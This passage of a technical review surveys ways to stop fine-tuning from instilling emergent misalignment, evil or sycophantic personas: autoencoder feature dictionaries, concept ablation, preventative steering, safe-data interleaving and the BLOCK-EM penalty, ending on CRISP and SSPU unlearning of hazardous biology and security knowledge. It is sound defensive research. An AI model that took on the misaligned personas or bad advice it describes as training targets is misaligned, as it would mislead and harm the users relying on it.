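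These comparisons involve gender and profession, which are among the easiest concepts to recognise. They also treat human judgements as the standard, though people could be wrong about the same features. Newer models may well be better judges than one from 2024, but a better judge still can't recover information that the examples don't contain. If the word "Lily" is left out of the examples, the judge can't tell that it is missing. Steering tests avoid labels by measuring what a feature does, but the searches that used them on GPT-4o and Llama had to start from a misaligned model.

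### Better dictionaries and groups of features

Some of these faults come from how autoencoders are trained, and a different training method can reduce them. Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka autoencoders to prevent splitting and absorption. Training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors of nested dictionaries, which range from the first few features to the full set. The smallest dictionary has no feature for Lily, so a more general feature has to represent her gender.

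On Gemma-2-2B, these autoencoders had much less absorption than standard ones. Karvonen and colleagues also found that they performed best on absorption among the types compared, while the simple ReLU design performed worst. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports similarly good results for a different hierarchical design.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that the small inner dictionaries, which lack room for every concept, tend to blend correlated concepts into the same feature. Matryoshka training therefore reduces holes but adds blended features, so an exclusion list that used to remove too little may now remove too much. Giving the inner dictionaries less weight partly fixed this and improved several scores.

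It is unclear how far such scores can be trusted. The benchmark derived from SHIFT, on which Matryoshka autoencoders also did best, failed the audit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. At the standard setting, two of four autoencoders scored worse the longer they were trained. When the test removed many features, scores on artificial data fell as the dictionary's true quality rose. When the audit compared four similar Matryoshka variants, the one that scored best changed with the random seed used in training. The case for Matryoshka autoencoders is therefore stronger on absorption, which the audit didn't cover, than on removing spurious correlations.

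A trainer can also keep the dictionary and exclude whole groups of related features. This requires a measure of which features belong together. The obvious choice is to group features that point in similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate the features for days, colours and temperatures. Correlating the strength of their activity failed too. Two other measures worked well. One was simply how often a feature is active when another one is. The other was the Ising model, borrowed from physics, which treats each feature i as on (s_i = 1) or off (s_i = −1) and fits the probability of each pattern of activity:

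p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

Here the first sum runs over pairs of features. h_i reflects how often feature i is active in general, and J_ij reflects how strongly features i and j tend to be active together after controlling for the other features. A strongly negative J_ij is as informative as a strongly positive one. For example, features for Monday and Tuesday are rarely active together because each covers part of the same concept.

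The comparison of measures covered only three features for each of three concepts. On a full dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as an unexpected group about uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers still call such grouping unreliable, because features that respond to several things blur the boundaries between groups. Bhalla and colleagues also used joint activity to form the clusters for their audit of preference data, and this comparison supports that choice. But features that each cover part of a concept may seldom occur in the same answer, so they could still end up in different clusters.

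### Giving a concept a known place

A trainer can choose where a model will represent a concept before training, rather than searching for it afterwards. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this with colours. Their networks compress a colour into four or five numbers, scale these to form a vector z of length one, and reconstruct the colour from z. They chose the direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0) for red and added a penalty of 1 − z·v for examples labelled as red. An example at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has a penalty of 0.4, which falls to zero as it moves to v. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples needed the label.

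Projecting out that direction after training raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28, slightly more than the network would get by always outputting mid-grey. The error for the other colours in the test stayed at zero. But when the researchers permanently deleted the weights for that dimension, the error rose to 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, because cyan, the opposite of red, had come to depend on the same dimension. To prevent this, they added penalties during training that pushed all colours away from the dimension, while the labelled examples pulled red towards it. Deletion then affected red but not cyan.

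A trainer therefore needs to know both where a concept is and that nothing else depends on the same place. This was possible in networks with one or two hidden layers of 10 or 16 units, trained from scratch on colours. The researchers reported the most selective of the best models from 60 training runs, so a typical run may be less selective. It is not yet known whether the method works in a language model, where a concept has far more neighbours than red does.

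*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) is easier to apply to an existing model, because it adds supervision to the autoencoder and leaves the model unchanged. The researchers first train an autoencoder in the ordinary way and find the feature most specific to each labelled concept. They then continue training with an extra loss of −log σ(a) whenever the concept is present, where a is the feature's value before the autoencoder discards weak activity. The loss is 0.69 when a is 0 and 0.05 when a is 3, so training makes the assigned feature respond strongly to its concept. Another loss term discourages correlations between the features for different kinds of concept, such as objects and styles. After this training, a concept can be removed by changing a single feature.

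They tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, with 20 objects and 50 styles. The method improved object removal by 9.22% compared with the best earlier method based on autoencoders, and by 28.4% when they removed nine objects in succession. Kim and colleagues object that one feature per concept is too restrictive for combinations such as dogs in a cartoon style. Their method lets a concept use several features, and training makes the patterns of activity more alike for examples with the same label and less alike for examples with different labels. They also tested on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and report less damage to related pictures.

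Labels are easy to get for an image generator because the prompt names the object and the style. A prompt doesn't usually show whether a language model's answer is flattering, so someone has to judge the answer. If every nurse in the recruiter's dataset is a woman, labelling the women also labels the nurses, and a feature trained on those labels may respond to both gender and profession. To separate the two, the trainer would need labelled text from elsewhere in which women do other jobs. Such text is plentiful for gender, but nobody can label an unwanted concept they haven't thought of yet, so the trainer would have to go back to searching a dictionary of features.

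## Removing or adding a direction in the activations during fine-tuning

Once a trainer has a direction for the unwanted concept, from a labelled dictionary or another source, two methods can keep fine-tuning from making the model rely on it. Both change the activations while the model processes the training text. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the direction, and preventative steering adds more of it. Both changes stop when training ends.

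### The two operations on one activation

Take the activation h = (2, 1) and the unwanted direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The component of h along d is h·d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts it:

h' = h − (h·d)d = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along d, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Steering adds a fixed amount instead. With a strength of α = 5,

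h' = h + αd = (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5)

and the component along d rises from 2 to 7. An activation with a component of −1 would rise to 4, so steering keeps the differences between texts. Ablation erases them, because every text ends up at zero.

The biographies example shows how ablation can go wrong. The two coordinates again stand for job vocabulary and gendered words, and h is the typical female nurse. The gender direction d includes some nursing vocabulary, as a direction learned from the recruiter's data might. Ablating d reduces the evidence for nursing from 2 to 0.8 and turns the gender signal slightly male. This is a small example of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' objection to ablation.

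### What each operation does to the gradient

Backpropagation passes the slope of the loss at h' back to h, then to the earlier layers. Under ablation, the slope loses its component along d on the way back. If the slope at h' is (1, 2), its component along d is 2.2, and the earlier layers receive

(1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24)

which has no component along d. Nothing in the loss now pushes the earlier layers to write more of the concept at that point. The layer that reads h' doesn't learn to respond to it either. In ordinary gradient descent, the update to a weight matrix W is a multiple of δh'ᵀ, where δ is the slope at the layer's output. The change in W's response to d is therefore proportional to h'·d, which is zero.

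With LoRA, the second protection is incomplete. The matrix A usually starts with random numbers, so it already responds a little to d, and this response reaches the output as B grows. But this change never lowers the loss, so we shouldn't expect it to favour the unwanted concept.

Steering doesn't alter the slope as it passes back, because adding a constant to h leaves its rate of change the same. It changes the point at which training measures the slope, (5, 5) instead of (2, 1). To see why this matters, let c be the component along d that reaches the later layers, and suppose that the data are easiest to fit at c = 4, with a loss of ½(c − 4)². The push on c is then 4 − c. If training fits the data perfectly and changes nothing else, the results are:

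| Intervention | c at the start | First push on the model's own component | Own component after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | +2 | 4 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 (blocked) | 2 |
| Steering, α = 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Steering, α = 5 | 7 | −3 | −1 |
| Steering, α = −2 | 0 | +4 | 6 |

The last column matters once the trainer lifts the intervention. If the intervention was ablation, the concept returns at about the base model's level, whereas SHIFT's rejected features stay at zero. The component may not be exactly 2, because an update made for another reason could have moved it up or down without affecting the loss while the ablation was in place.

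Steering at exactly the right strength has the same result as ablation. Stronger steering leaves the model with less of the concept than it started with, because training compensates for the excess. Steering away from the concept (last row) makes the model learn it more strongly. Bhalla and colleagues propose this for concepts a trainer wants to reinforce.

### Thin evidence for concept ablation

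There is little independent evidence on concept ablation fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* has the fullest re-run, using the technique as a baseline for a competing method. That method trains a LoRA adapter to show only the unwanted trait, attaches it with its weights frozen during the real fine-tuning, and then discards it. This resembles preventative steering but uses an adapter instead of a vector.

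The researchers used the same add-on to find the directions to ablate. They had the model answer 512 prompts with it attached, then ran the model over these answers with and without it and subtracted the activations at three layers. For each layer, they kept the five directions along which the differences varied most. A language model read the passages that were most active at either end of each direction and scored their relevance to the unwanted trait from 0 to 100. The researchers ablated the directions that scored at least 70. For several directions at once, the formula becomes

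h' = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q have length one and are at right angles to each other. With a single column, this is the operation worked above.

The original method finds directions by comparing the base model with a model fine-tuned on the task data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait. The experiment used the add-on instead, so it tested a variant of the method. The add-on should give cleaner directions because it learned only the unwanted trait.

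The study covered nine setups with models from five families, each pairing a trait to learn with one to avoid. In one, the training data were dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to pick up the French without becoming misaligned. Averaged over the nine setups, the new add-ons gave a better compromise between keeping one trait and suppressing the other than concept ablation did. Among the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best compromises. Steering worked in two of three setups with traits that a prompt couldn't bring out, while concept ablation was only slightly better than inoculation prompting in those three.

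These averages are not enough to conclude that concept ablation is the weaker method. Their confidence intervals are wide, and the results varied a lot between setups. The comparison also favored steering and prompting in the four emergent misalignment setups, where the researchers tried three versions of each and kept the best but did not do this for concept ablation.

Two related experiments show that ablating directions or features during training can have strong effects, both good and bad. Nadaf's removal of persona directions eliminated both the misalignment and the narrow behaviour. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked autoencoder features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. Blocking features that represented artefacts in the text improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made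 them worse, so the improvement depended on which features were blocked.

### Why steering towards a trait can prevent it

More researchers have re-run preventative steering. The direction, e, is usually a persona vector. They compute it much as Nghiem and colleagues computed their trait directions, for example by subtracting the average activation in helpful answers from the average in evil ones. Unlike d in the worked example, this vector keeps its original length. Steering at α = 5 therefore adds five times that difference, which makes overshooting likely.

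Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied how steering during fine-tuning protects a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion parameters, on answers written in an evil persona. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model for evil from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary training and 33.3 after training with steering at α = 2. On a milder dataset, steering reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

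Before training, the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which training would push the activations was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with it. Both values are small, but the change of sign means that training with steering would push against the trait. After training with steering, once steering was switched off, the activations were 7.0 units below the base model's level along the evil vector. After training without steering, they were 5.7 units above it. The drop below the base model's level is the overshoot in the fourth row of the table.

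It also complicates the usual explanation, that steering supplies the trait so that the weights don't need to learn it. If that were all, adding the vector should make the training data easier to predict. Grant and colleagues found that it did so only at low strengths, with the lowest loss at α = 0.75. At α = 2 the loss was higher than with no steering at all, yet the protection was better, and it kept improving up to α = 9, where the evil score was 2.8. The two measurements are linked by the chain rule:

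dL/dα = sum over tokens of (slope of the loss at that token) · e

As α increases, the loss stops falling at the point where the total push along e changes sign. Beyond that point, the model has more of the trait than it needs to fit the data, so training pushes against the trait.

They then changed the gradient directly for one epoch (one pass through the data), without steering. When they forced the gradient's component along the evil vector to point away from the trait at every layer, the evil score fell from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards the trait while training on harmless answers raised the score from 0.0 to 97.7, though this also made answers much less coherent. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect. The sign of the gradient's component along the evil vector therefore affects what the model learns.

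Removing the component altogether, however, gave no protection, and the score was 89.6. Ablation removes the same component of the gradient, but it also hides the concept from later layers. In this test, later layers could still read the concept and learn to respond to it more strongly. If ablation works, hiding the concept probably accounts for much of its effect. The test covered only one direction for one trait, so this conclusion is tentative.

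Two results count against another possible explanation, that the model learns to be evil only when the vector is present. If the vector were only a cue, any vector should work, but a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place and a vector for sycophancy left 95%. Compared with continued training without steering, steering also reduced by 61 points a trait that a model had already learned, which would be hard to explain if the vector were only a cue.

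### Uneven protection and a cost to harmless learning

To see what else steering prevents a model from learning, Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters. A selective defence would let the model learn to write in capitals without learning to be evil. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the output was in capitals, compared with 50.8% after training with steering at α = 2. Steering at α = 3 or more nearly eliminated the evil but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. The evil vector presumably contains little about typography, so steering can also block learning unrelated to the unwanted concept.

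The protection also varied by trait and model. On the same Qwen model, steering reduced hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the evil score was still 55.8 with steering, compared with 0.9 with inoculation prompting. On a smaller Qwen3 model, steering at α = 3 nearly eliminated pirate speech but left hallucination at 98.5.

Measuring the cosine before training gave some warning of these failures. For hallucination on the Qwen3 model, training without steering already pushed slightly against the vector, so steering had no push towards the trait to reverse. The cosine also correctly predicted that the evil vector would reduce sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would do little against evil. It doesn't guarantee that steering will work, since steering strongly reversed the push towards hallucination on the larger model, which still hallucinated almost as much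 as it did without steering. But the check takes little compute and can be run before any is used on fine-tuning.

### A comparison of defences on harmful data

Kaczér and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of preventative steering with other defences. They imagined a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to prevent emergent misalignment without making the service useless. They tested five kinds of defence:

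- A KL penalty, which charges the model for predicting the training answers differently from the base model. The loss becomes the usual loss plus λ times the KL divergence, with λ = 0.1.
- LDIFS, which penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer.
- Preventative steering with an evil persona vector, at α = 5.
- Inoculation prompting, with an instruction to be evil.
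- Interleaving, which mixes in safe answers to harmless questions, equal to 5% of the data.

For the last, they compared random examples with examples selected with the help of deliberately misaligned models. The score for an example is

s = (average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε)

where the small constant ε keeps very easy examples from dominating. If the misaligned models average a loss of 3 on an answer and the aligned model has a loss of 1, the score is about 2. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so the preferred version also filters these out. The researchers call it Interleaving++.

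The four harmful datasets contained insecure code and subtly bad advice about law, medicine and security. Each had 6,000 examples, of which 5,400 were used for training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA, then repeated the experiments on the 32-billion-parameter version. They tested for emergent misalignment with eight general questions in three formats each, and for the narrow behaviour with 30 held-out questions from each dataset.

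The table gives the smaller model's results in per cent. The first number in each pair is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, which should be low. The second is the share of misaligned answers to questions in the domain of the fine-tuning data, which the researchers want to stay high as a sign that the model can still learn from the customer's data. The last column is the share of incoherent answers to general questions, averaged over the four datasets.

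| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.1 / 3.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 1.9 | 1.1 |
| None | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 | 17.8 |
| Preventative steering | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 4.1 |
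| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 / 53.2 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 17.9 / 14.7 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving, selected | 0.4 / 51.9 | 2.4 / 22.1 | 3.4 / 53.5 | 2.9 / 17.9 | 17.0 |
| Interleaving++ | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 | 13.4 |

Preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average, slightly more than the 94.3% for Interleaving++. But it also reduced the narrow behaviour on three of the four datasets, by 83% for legal advice, 63% for security and 43% for medicine. Only insecure code was unaffected. This may be because a vector for evil is more closely related to giving people harmful advice than to hiding a flaw in a program.

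Each score in the table comes from a single run, so the gap of about two points between the two best defences is weak evidence that one is better. The researchers also chose the strength of each defence partly from results on these same questions. Weaker steering gave inconsistent results. On code, α = 1 reduced misalignment to 0.7% but made 55% of the answers to general questions incoherent, compared with 3% at α = 5. On medical advice, α = 1.5 removed 93% of the emergent misalignment and kept almost all of the narrow behaviour. A trainer could therefore get a better compromise by tuning the strength for each dataset, but would need to measure both the emergent misalignment and the narrow behaviour.

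The larger model is a cleaner test because the researchers reused the settings they had chosen for the smaller one. Steering reduced emergent misalignment by about 98%, but it also almost eliminated the narrow behaviour for legal advice (from 31.3% to 0.9%) and medical advice (from 64.3% to 3.2%). Interleaving++ kept most of the narrow behaviour but left more emergent misalignment, between 4% and 8% on the three advice datasets. Raising the share of added data from 5% to 50% reduced emergent misalignment to below 0.5%.

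Losing the narrow behaviour is a drawback only if the trainer wanted the model to learn it. A trainer who finds bad medical advice in a dataset would not want that, and steering works very well for them here. The researchers, however, use bad advice as a stand-in for whatever a customer legitimately wants to teach. This makes the test demanding, but it can overstate how much steering harms the learning of ordinary tasks, which may have nothing to do with evil.

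### Harmless tasks and reinforcement learning

Three harmless datasets test this more directly. The first, OpSwap, contains arithmetic problems with the symbols' meanings swapped, so a plus sign may mean multiplication. Ordinary training scored 30% to 38% on the three altered versions, and steering did about as well. Training with the KL penalty scored 0% or 1%, because the penalty discouraged the changes that the task required.

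FoQA is a set of questions about texts in Faroese, a language that is rare in training data. The model scored 41.6% after ordinary training and 48.8% with steering, and the improvement held over five runs with different random seeds. Kaczér and colleagues can't fully explain the improvement, but suggest that the vector may prevent overfitting. The KL penalty didn't hurt performance on this more realistic task either, with a score of 44.6%.

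Steering failed badly on the third dataset, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on it using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They averaged the results over three seeds.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.66% |
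| With steering, α = 1 | 66.00% |
| With steering, α = 5 | 38.33% |
| With a KL penalty | 87.66% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.00% |
| With 5% interleaved safe data | 91.30% |

The likely reason is that in reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates while the vector is distorting it, and if few of them are correct, there is little to reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the training text stays the same however much the vector distorts the model. At α = 5, the finished model was worse than an untrained one, even with the vector switched off. Results varied considerably between seeds, but steering at α = 1 also gave no improvement, so the problem isn't limited to extreme settings.

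None of the three datasets in these tests of harmless tasks contains the unwanted trait, so the tests can't show whether a defence separates wanted from unwanted behaviour within the same answers. The experiment with capital letters does test this, and steering at α = 2 reduced the harmless behaviour by about half. Supervised results on clean data, such as the Faroese questions, therefore make steering look more selective than it is.

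### When adding safe data is the better choice

The results support Kaczér and colleagues' preference for Interleaving++, at least for a company that doesn't know what its customers will train on. Interleaving++ preserved learning in every supervised test, and simple interleaving was safe with reinforcement learning, where steering did serious damage. Interleaving++ also worked on insecure code, even though the researchers had selected the safe examples using models trained only on bad advice, so the harmful data used for selection doesn't need to closely match the harmful data a customer trains on.

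With this method, about 13% of the smaller model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 4% for steering. For the larger model, using answers written by the original model reduced incoherence from 7.7% to 1.8% at similar levels of misalignment, which suggests that the style of the added text caused part of the incoherence.

Both methods need little computing time. Calculating a persona vector took less than one GPU-hour (an hour on a single graphics processor). Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidate examples with three misaligned models takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for a hundred fine-tuning runs. Interleaving also adds 5% to the data in every run, and someone must first train the misaligned models. Steering needs only the base model and a description of the trait, so it remains attractive for supervised fine-tuning when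 the trainer can name the trait and can accept losing some of the other things the data teach.

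## Penalising chosen features in the training loss

A trainer can add a term to the training loss that grows when an unwanted feature becomes more active, instead of ablating or steering. This term discourages the model from using that feature to fit the data. BLOCK-EM, the latent-blocking method of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, applies this idea to emergent misalignment. Other researchers have used similar terms to remove dangerous knowledge from a model or to preserve its refusals.

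### The latent-blocking loss

BLOCK-EM holds down the chosen features that rose in the misaligned copy and keeps up those that fell. The loss for the new fine-tuning run is

L_total = L_task + λ L_block

where L_task is the usual loss on the training answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each token of an answer, every feature to hold down adds

ReLU(z_tuned − z_base)²

to L_block, and every feature to keep up adds

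ReLU(z_base − z_tuned)²

As before, z_tuned and z_base are the feature's activations in the model being trained and in the frozen copy of the base model. L_block is the average of these sums over the answer tokens only.

Take three features at a single token:

| Aim | Base model | Model in training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold down | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5² = 2.25 |
| Hold down | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
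| Keep up | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0² = 1 |

The total is 3.25, which λ then multiplies.

The penalty is one-sided, so the feature that fell from 1.0 to 0.8 adds nothing to it. A two-sided penalty would add 0.2² = 0.04 for the fall and push the feature back up, towards the behaviour the trainer wants to avoid.

The comparison with the base model matters because many features have legitimate uses. Suppose a penalised feature responds to descriptions of fraud, and its activation is 3 when the base model explains how a pyramid scheme works. A squared penalty on the activation itself would be 9 before any training, whereas the penalty measured against the frozen copy is zero. The activation allowed without penalty varies from token to token, because the copy processes the same text. This makes the constraint lenient where the text already activates the feature in the base model. If bad financial advice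 does so, for example, the model in training can activate the feature just as strongly without penalty.

Because of the square, small excesses are cheap. At an excess of e, the penalty pushes back with a slope of 2λe. If raising the feature lowers the task loss by g per unit, the two balance at

e = g/(2λ)

With g = 0.5, the excess settles at 0.025 when λ is 10 and at 0.0025 when λ is 100. A larger λ brings the feature closer to the base model's level, but it always stays above that level.

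The experiments use values of λ up to 100,000, which are less extreme than they look because the features' average activity often changes very little. When choosing features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu gave extra attention to those whose average activity had shifted by at least 0.042. A rise of 0.042 at every token adds only 0.0018 to L_block, or 1.8 to the total loss at λ = 1,000. For the same reason, a penalty close to zero during training doesn't prove that the features' activity has stayed the same.

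The penalty has a weakness when it is used to keep a feature active. If the input to the autoencoder's ReLU is negative, the feature is zero, and small changes in the activations leave it there. The penalty is then at its largest, but its gradient is zero, so it can't guide training to reactivate the feature at that token.

### Results on bad financial advice

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA for one pass through 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, with a penalty on 20 features at layer 20. They tested for emergent misalignment with 29 questions they had not used to choose the features. Two other language models graded each answer for severity from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The graders counted incoherent answers separately.

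The base model gave no misaligned answers, but after ordinary fine-tuning 40% were misaligned. With the penalty, this fell to 21% at λ = 1,000, where incoherence was negligible, and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, where 12% of the answers were incoherent. A grader can't label an incoherent answer misaligned, so incoherence may account for part of the improvement at the higher setting. It can't account for most of it, because even if all the incoherent answers would otherwise have been misaligned, the total would be 14.8%, still far below 40%. Refusals stayed rare, so the model wasn't avoiding the questions either.

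As in the study by Kaczér and colleagues, the method must also let the model learn the narrow behaviour, in this case giving bad financial advice. At λ = 1,000, the model gave such advice about as often as without the penalty, and the rate stayed high under stronger penalties. The task loss rose only modestly. Repeating the whole experiment with bad health advice, including a new search for features, gave the same pattern.

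The penalty acts on the activations after layer 20 of 32, so its gradient reaches only the weights up to that layer. Layers 21 to 32 learn from the task loss alone and may partly undo its effect. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those later layers, misalignment fell from 38% without the penalty to 3% with it. Even at λ = 50,000, answers were about as coherent as without the penalty, and the model learned the task just as well. Freezing the later layers thus removes the main drawback of a strong penalty, incoherent answers, at least for a single pass through the data. The result also suggests that answers became incoherent because the later layers adapted to activations that the penalty was holding in place, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

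Applying the penalty at the last layer also leaves no unconstrained layers after it, but this worked much less well, even with a new search for features there. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the dictionary for that layer came from a version of Llama without chat training. But the result fits the general view that middle layers represent broad concepts while the last layers are closer to particular words.

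### Six domains and four rival methods

Ustaomeroglu and Qu achieved the 93% average reduction across six domains with λ = 13,000 and the features from the financial experiment. At that setting, incoherent answers increased by 2.72 percentage points, and models gave the intended bad advice 4.14% less often in relative terms, so a rate of 80%, for example, would fall to about 77%. Separate searches on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model also led to large reductions without much loss on the task.

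A larger set of 42 features, drawn from several searches, did better still, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. Its figures for the reduction in misalignment range from 95% to 98%, and its figures for the improvement on the target task are 25% and 40%. Any improvement on the task is surprising, because the penalty restricts learning, and the researchers don't explain it.

The researchers compared BLOCK-EM with four other methods: inoculation prompting, preventative steering, a KL penalty, and steering the fine-tuned model away from the trait whenever it answers. They tried each method at several strengths and plotted the reduction in misalignment against the change in task performance, averaged over the six domains. For a similar drop in task performance, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than the others. It also beat the KL penalty when the researchers counted both misaligned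 and incoherent answers as failures, so that a method couldn't score better by making the model write nonsense.

Kaczér and colleagues also found weaknesses in the first three of these alternatives. The method that did best in their study mixes selected safe examples into the training data, but neither their study nor the BLOCK-EM paper compares it with latent blocking.

The two rankings have therefore not been tested against each other. Their reported results are close. BLOCK-EM achieved a 93% reduction with a 4% loss on the task, and the selected safe examples achieved 94% with almost no loss. But the models, questions and graders were different, so we can't tell from these numbers which method is better. Both methods need misaligned models beforehand, and latent blocking also has to run the frozen copy at every training step. A trainer who already has a good set of safe examples has little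 reason yet to prefer latent blocking.

### Removing knowledge with CRISP

Latent blocking is meant to stop a model from learning something new, but a similar penalty can make a model lose something it already has, which is called unlearning. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses such a penalty to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. It changes the model's weights using LoRA, and the finished model runs without an autoencoder. Setting the relevant features to zero whenever the model runs would be simpler, but anyone with a copy of the weights can switch that off.

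CRISP finds features by comparing two collections of text, so it doesn't need a misaligned model. The target collection contains what the model should forget, such as papers on expert-level virology, and the retained collection contains related harmless material, such as general biology. For each feature, CRISP counts the tokens on which it is active in each collection and subtracts the retained count from the target count. It keeps the features with the largest differences, then discards those whose ratio of total activity on the target text to total activity on the retained text is too low. For example, if a feature is active on 900 target tokens and 100 retained ones, the difference is 800. If its activity adds up to 1,800 on the target text and 60 on the retained text, the ratio is 30.

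Training then minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L_total = α L_unlearn + β L_retain + γ L_coherence

L_unlearn is the average activation of the chosen features on the target text, plus a multiple of the average activation of all features on the same text. L_retain is the squared distance between the new model's activations and the original model's on the retained text. L_coherence is the same distance, measured at the final layer on 20 harmless sentences about the target subject, such as an explanation of how vaccines work. It is meant to keep the model fluent when a harmless question comes close to the forbidden material.

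CRISP's penalty is stricter than BLOCK-EM's. If a chosen feature has an activation of 2 in both the original model and the new one, BLOCK-EM's penalty is zero, while CRISP's is 2 and reaches zero only when the feature is off. This strictness is workable because CRISP applies the penalty only to the target text, so the same feature can stay active on harmless text, where L_retain protects it.

Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with two earlier unlearning methods on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction, and ELM trains the model to respond to the target concept as it would to a harmless alternative. The team tried 200 settings of each method and chose the best on separate validation questions. Each pair of numbers below gives accuracy on hazardous questions,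 where 25% is chance and lower is better, followed by accuracy on harmless questions from the same field.

| Method | Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | Biology, Gemma-2-2B | Security, Llama-3.1-8B | Security, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3 / 76.8 | 55.3 / 55.3 | 41.0 / 54.0 | 33.9 / 39.0 |
| ELM | 41.4 / 62.2 | 27.8 / 40.5 | 30.8 / 53.0 | 28.9 / 29.0 |
| RMU | 34.5 / 67.8 | 27.8 / 48.8 | 33.7 / 55.0 | 28.7 / 36.0 |
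| CRISP | 30.9 / 74.1 | 29.7 / 54.5 | 29.4 / 53.0 | 27.3 / 38.0 |

The biology results are the most convincing. On Llama, CRISP removed more hazardous knowledge than either competing method and lost less than three points on harmless biology, compared with nine for RMU. On Gemma, it removed slightly less hazardous knowledge than the others but kept nearly all the harmless knowledge. The security results are less informative because the original models had little security knowledge to remove. Gemma started only nine points above chance.

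Even with the coherence term, CRISP lowered the fluency of Llama's answers about biology from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. RMU and ELM lowered it further, to 0.56 and 0.25 respectively. When the researchers tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama, RMU had a better overall score than CRISP, 58.0 against 53.8.

Most of the features that CRISP selected for biology had fitting labels, such as viral infections and the spread of disease, but two in Gemma had labels about flowers and financial crises. The "flowers" feature also responded to text about how viruses replicate, and the "financial crises" feature responded to poisonings and terrorist attacks. A person choosing from labels alone would probably have left both out, while the automatic procedure included them and may have suppressed some harmless content as well.

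These experiments show that a penalty on features can change a model's weights fairly selectively. Because the training was meant only to make the model forget, the experiments don't show that a penalty can separate what a model should learn from what it shouldn't. Ashuach and colleagues also caution that some of the knowledge may survive in a form their features don't capture, and they leave open whether a determined attacker could recover it.

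### Redirecting activations with SSPU

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also starts from autoencoder features but doesn't penalise their activity. Its method, SSPU, uses the features to define two sets of directions, then moves the activations into one set and restricts weight changes to the other.

The relevant directions come from features that respond strongly to the hazardous text compared with ordinary text. The irrelevant directions come from the features that respond least to the hazardous text. At each training step, the method draws a random vector, keeps only its part along the irrelevant directions, and rescales it to a fixed length to get a target c. The loss has three terms:

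- On hazardous text, the squared distance between the activations and c.
- On ordinary text, a multiple of the squared distance between the new activations and the original ones.
- For the weights, a multiple of the squared size of any change that lies outside the relevant directions.

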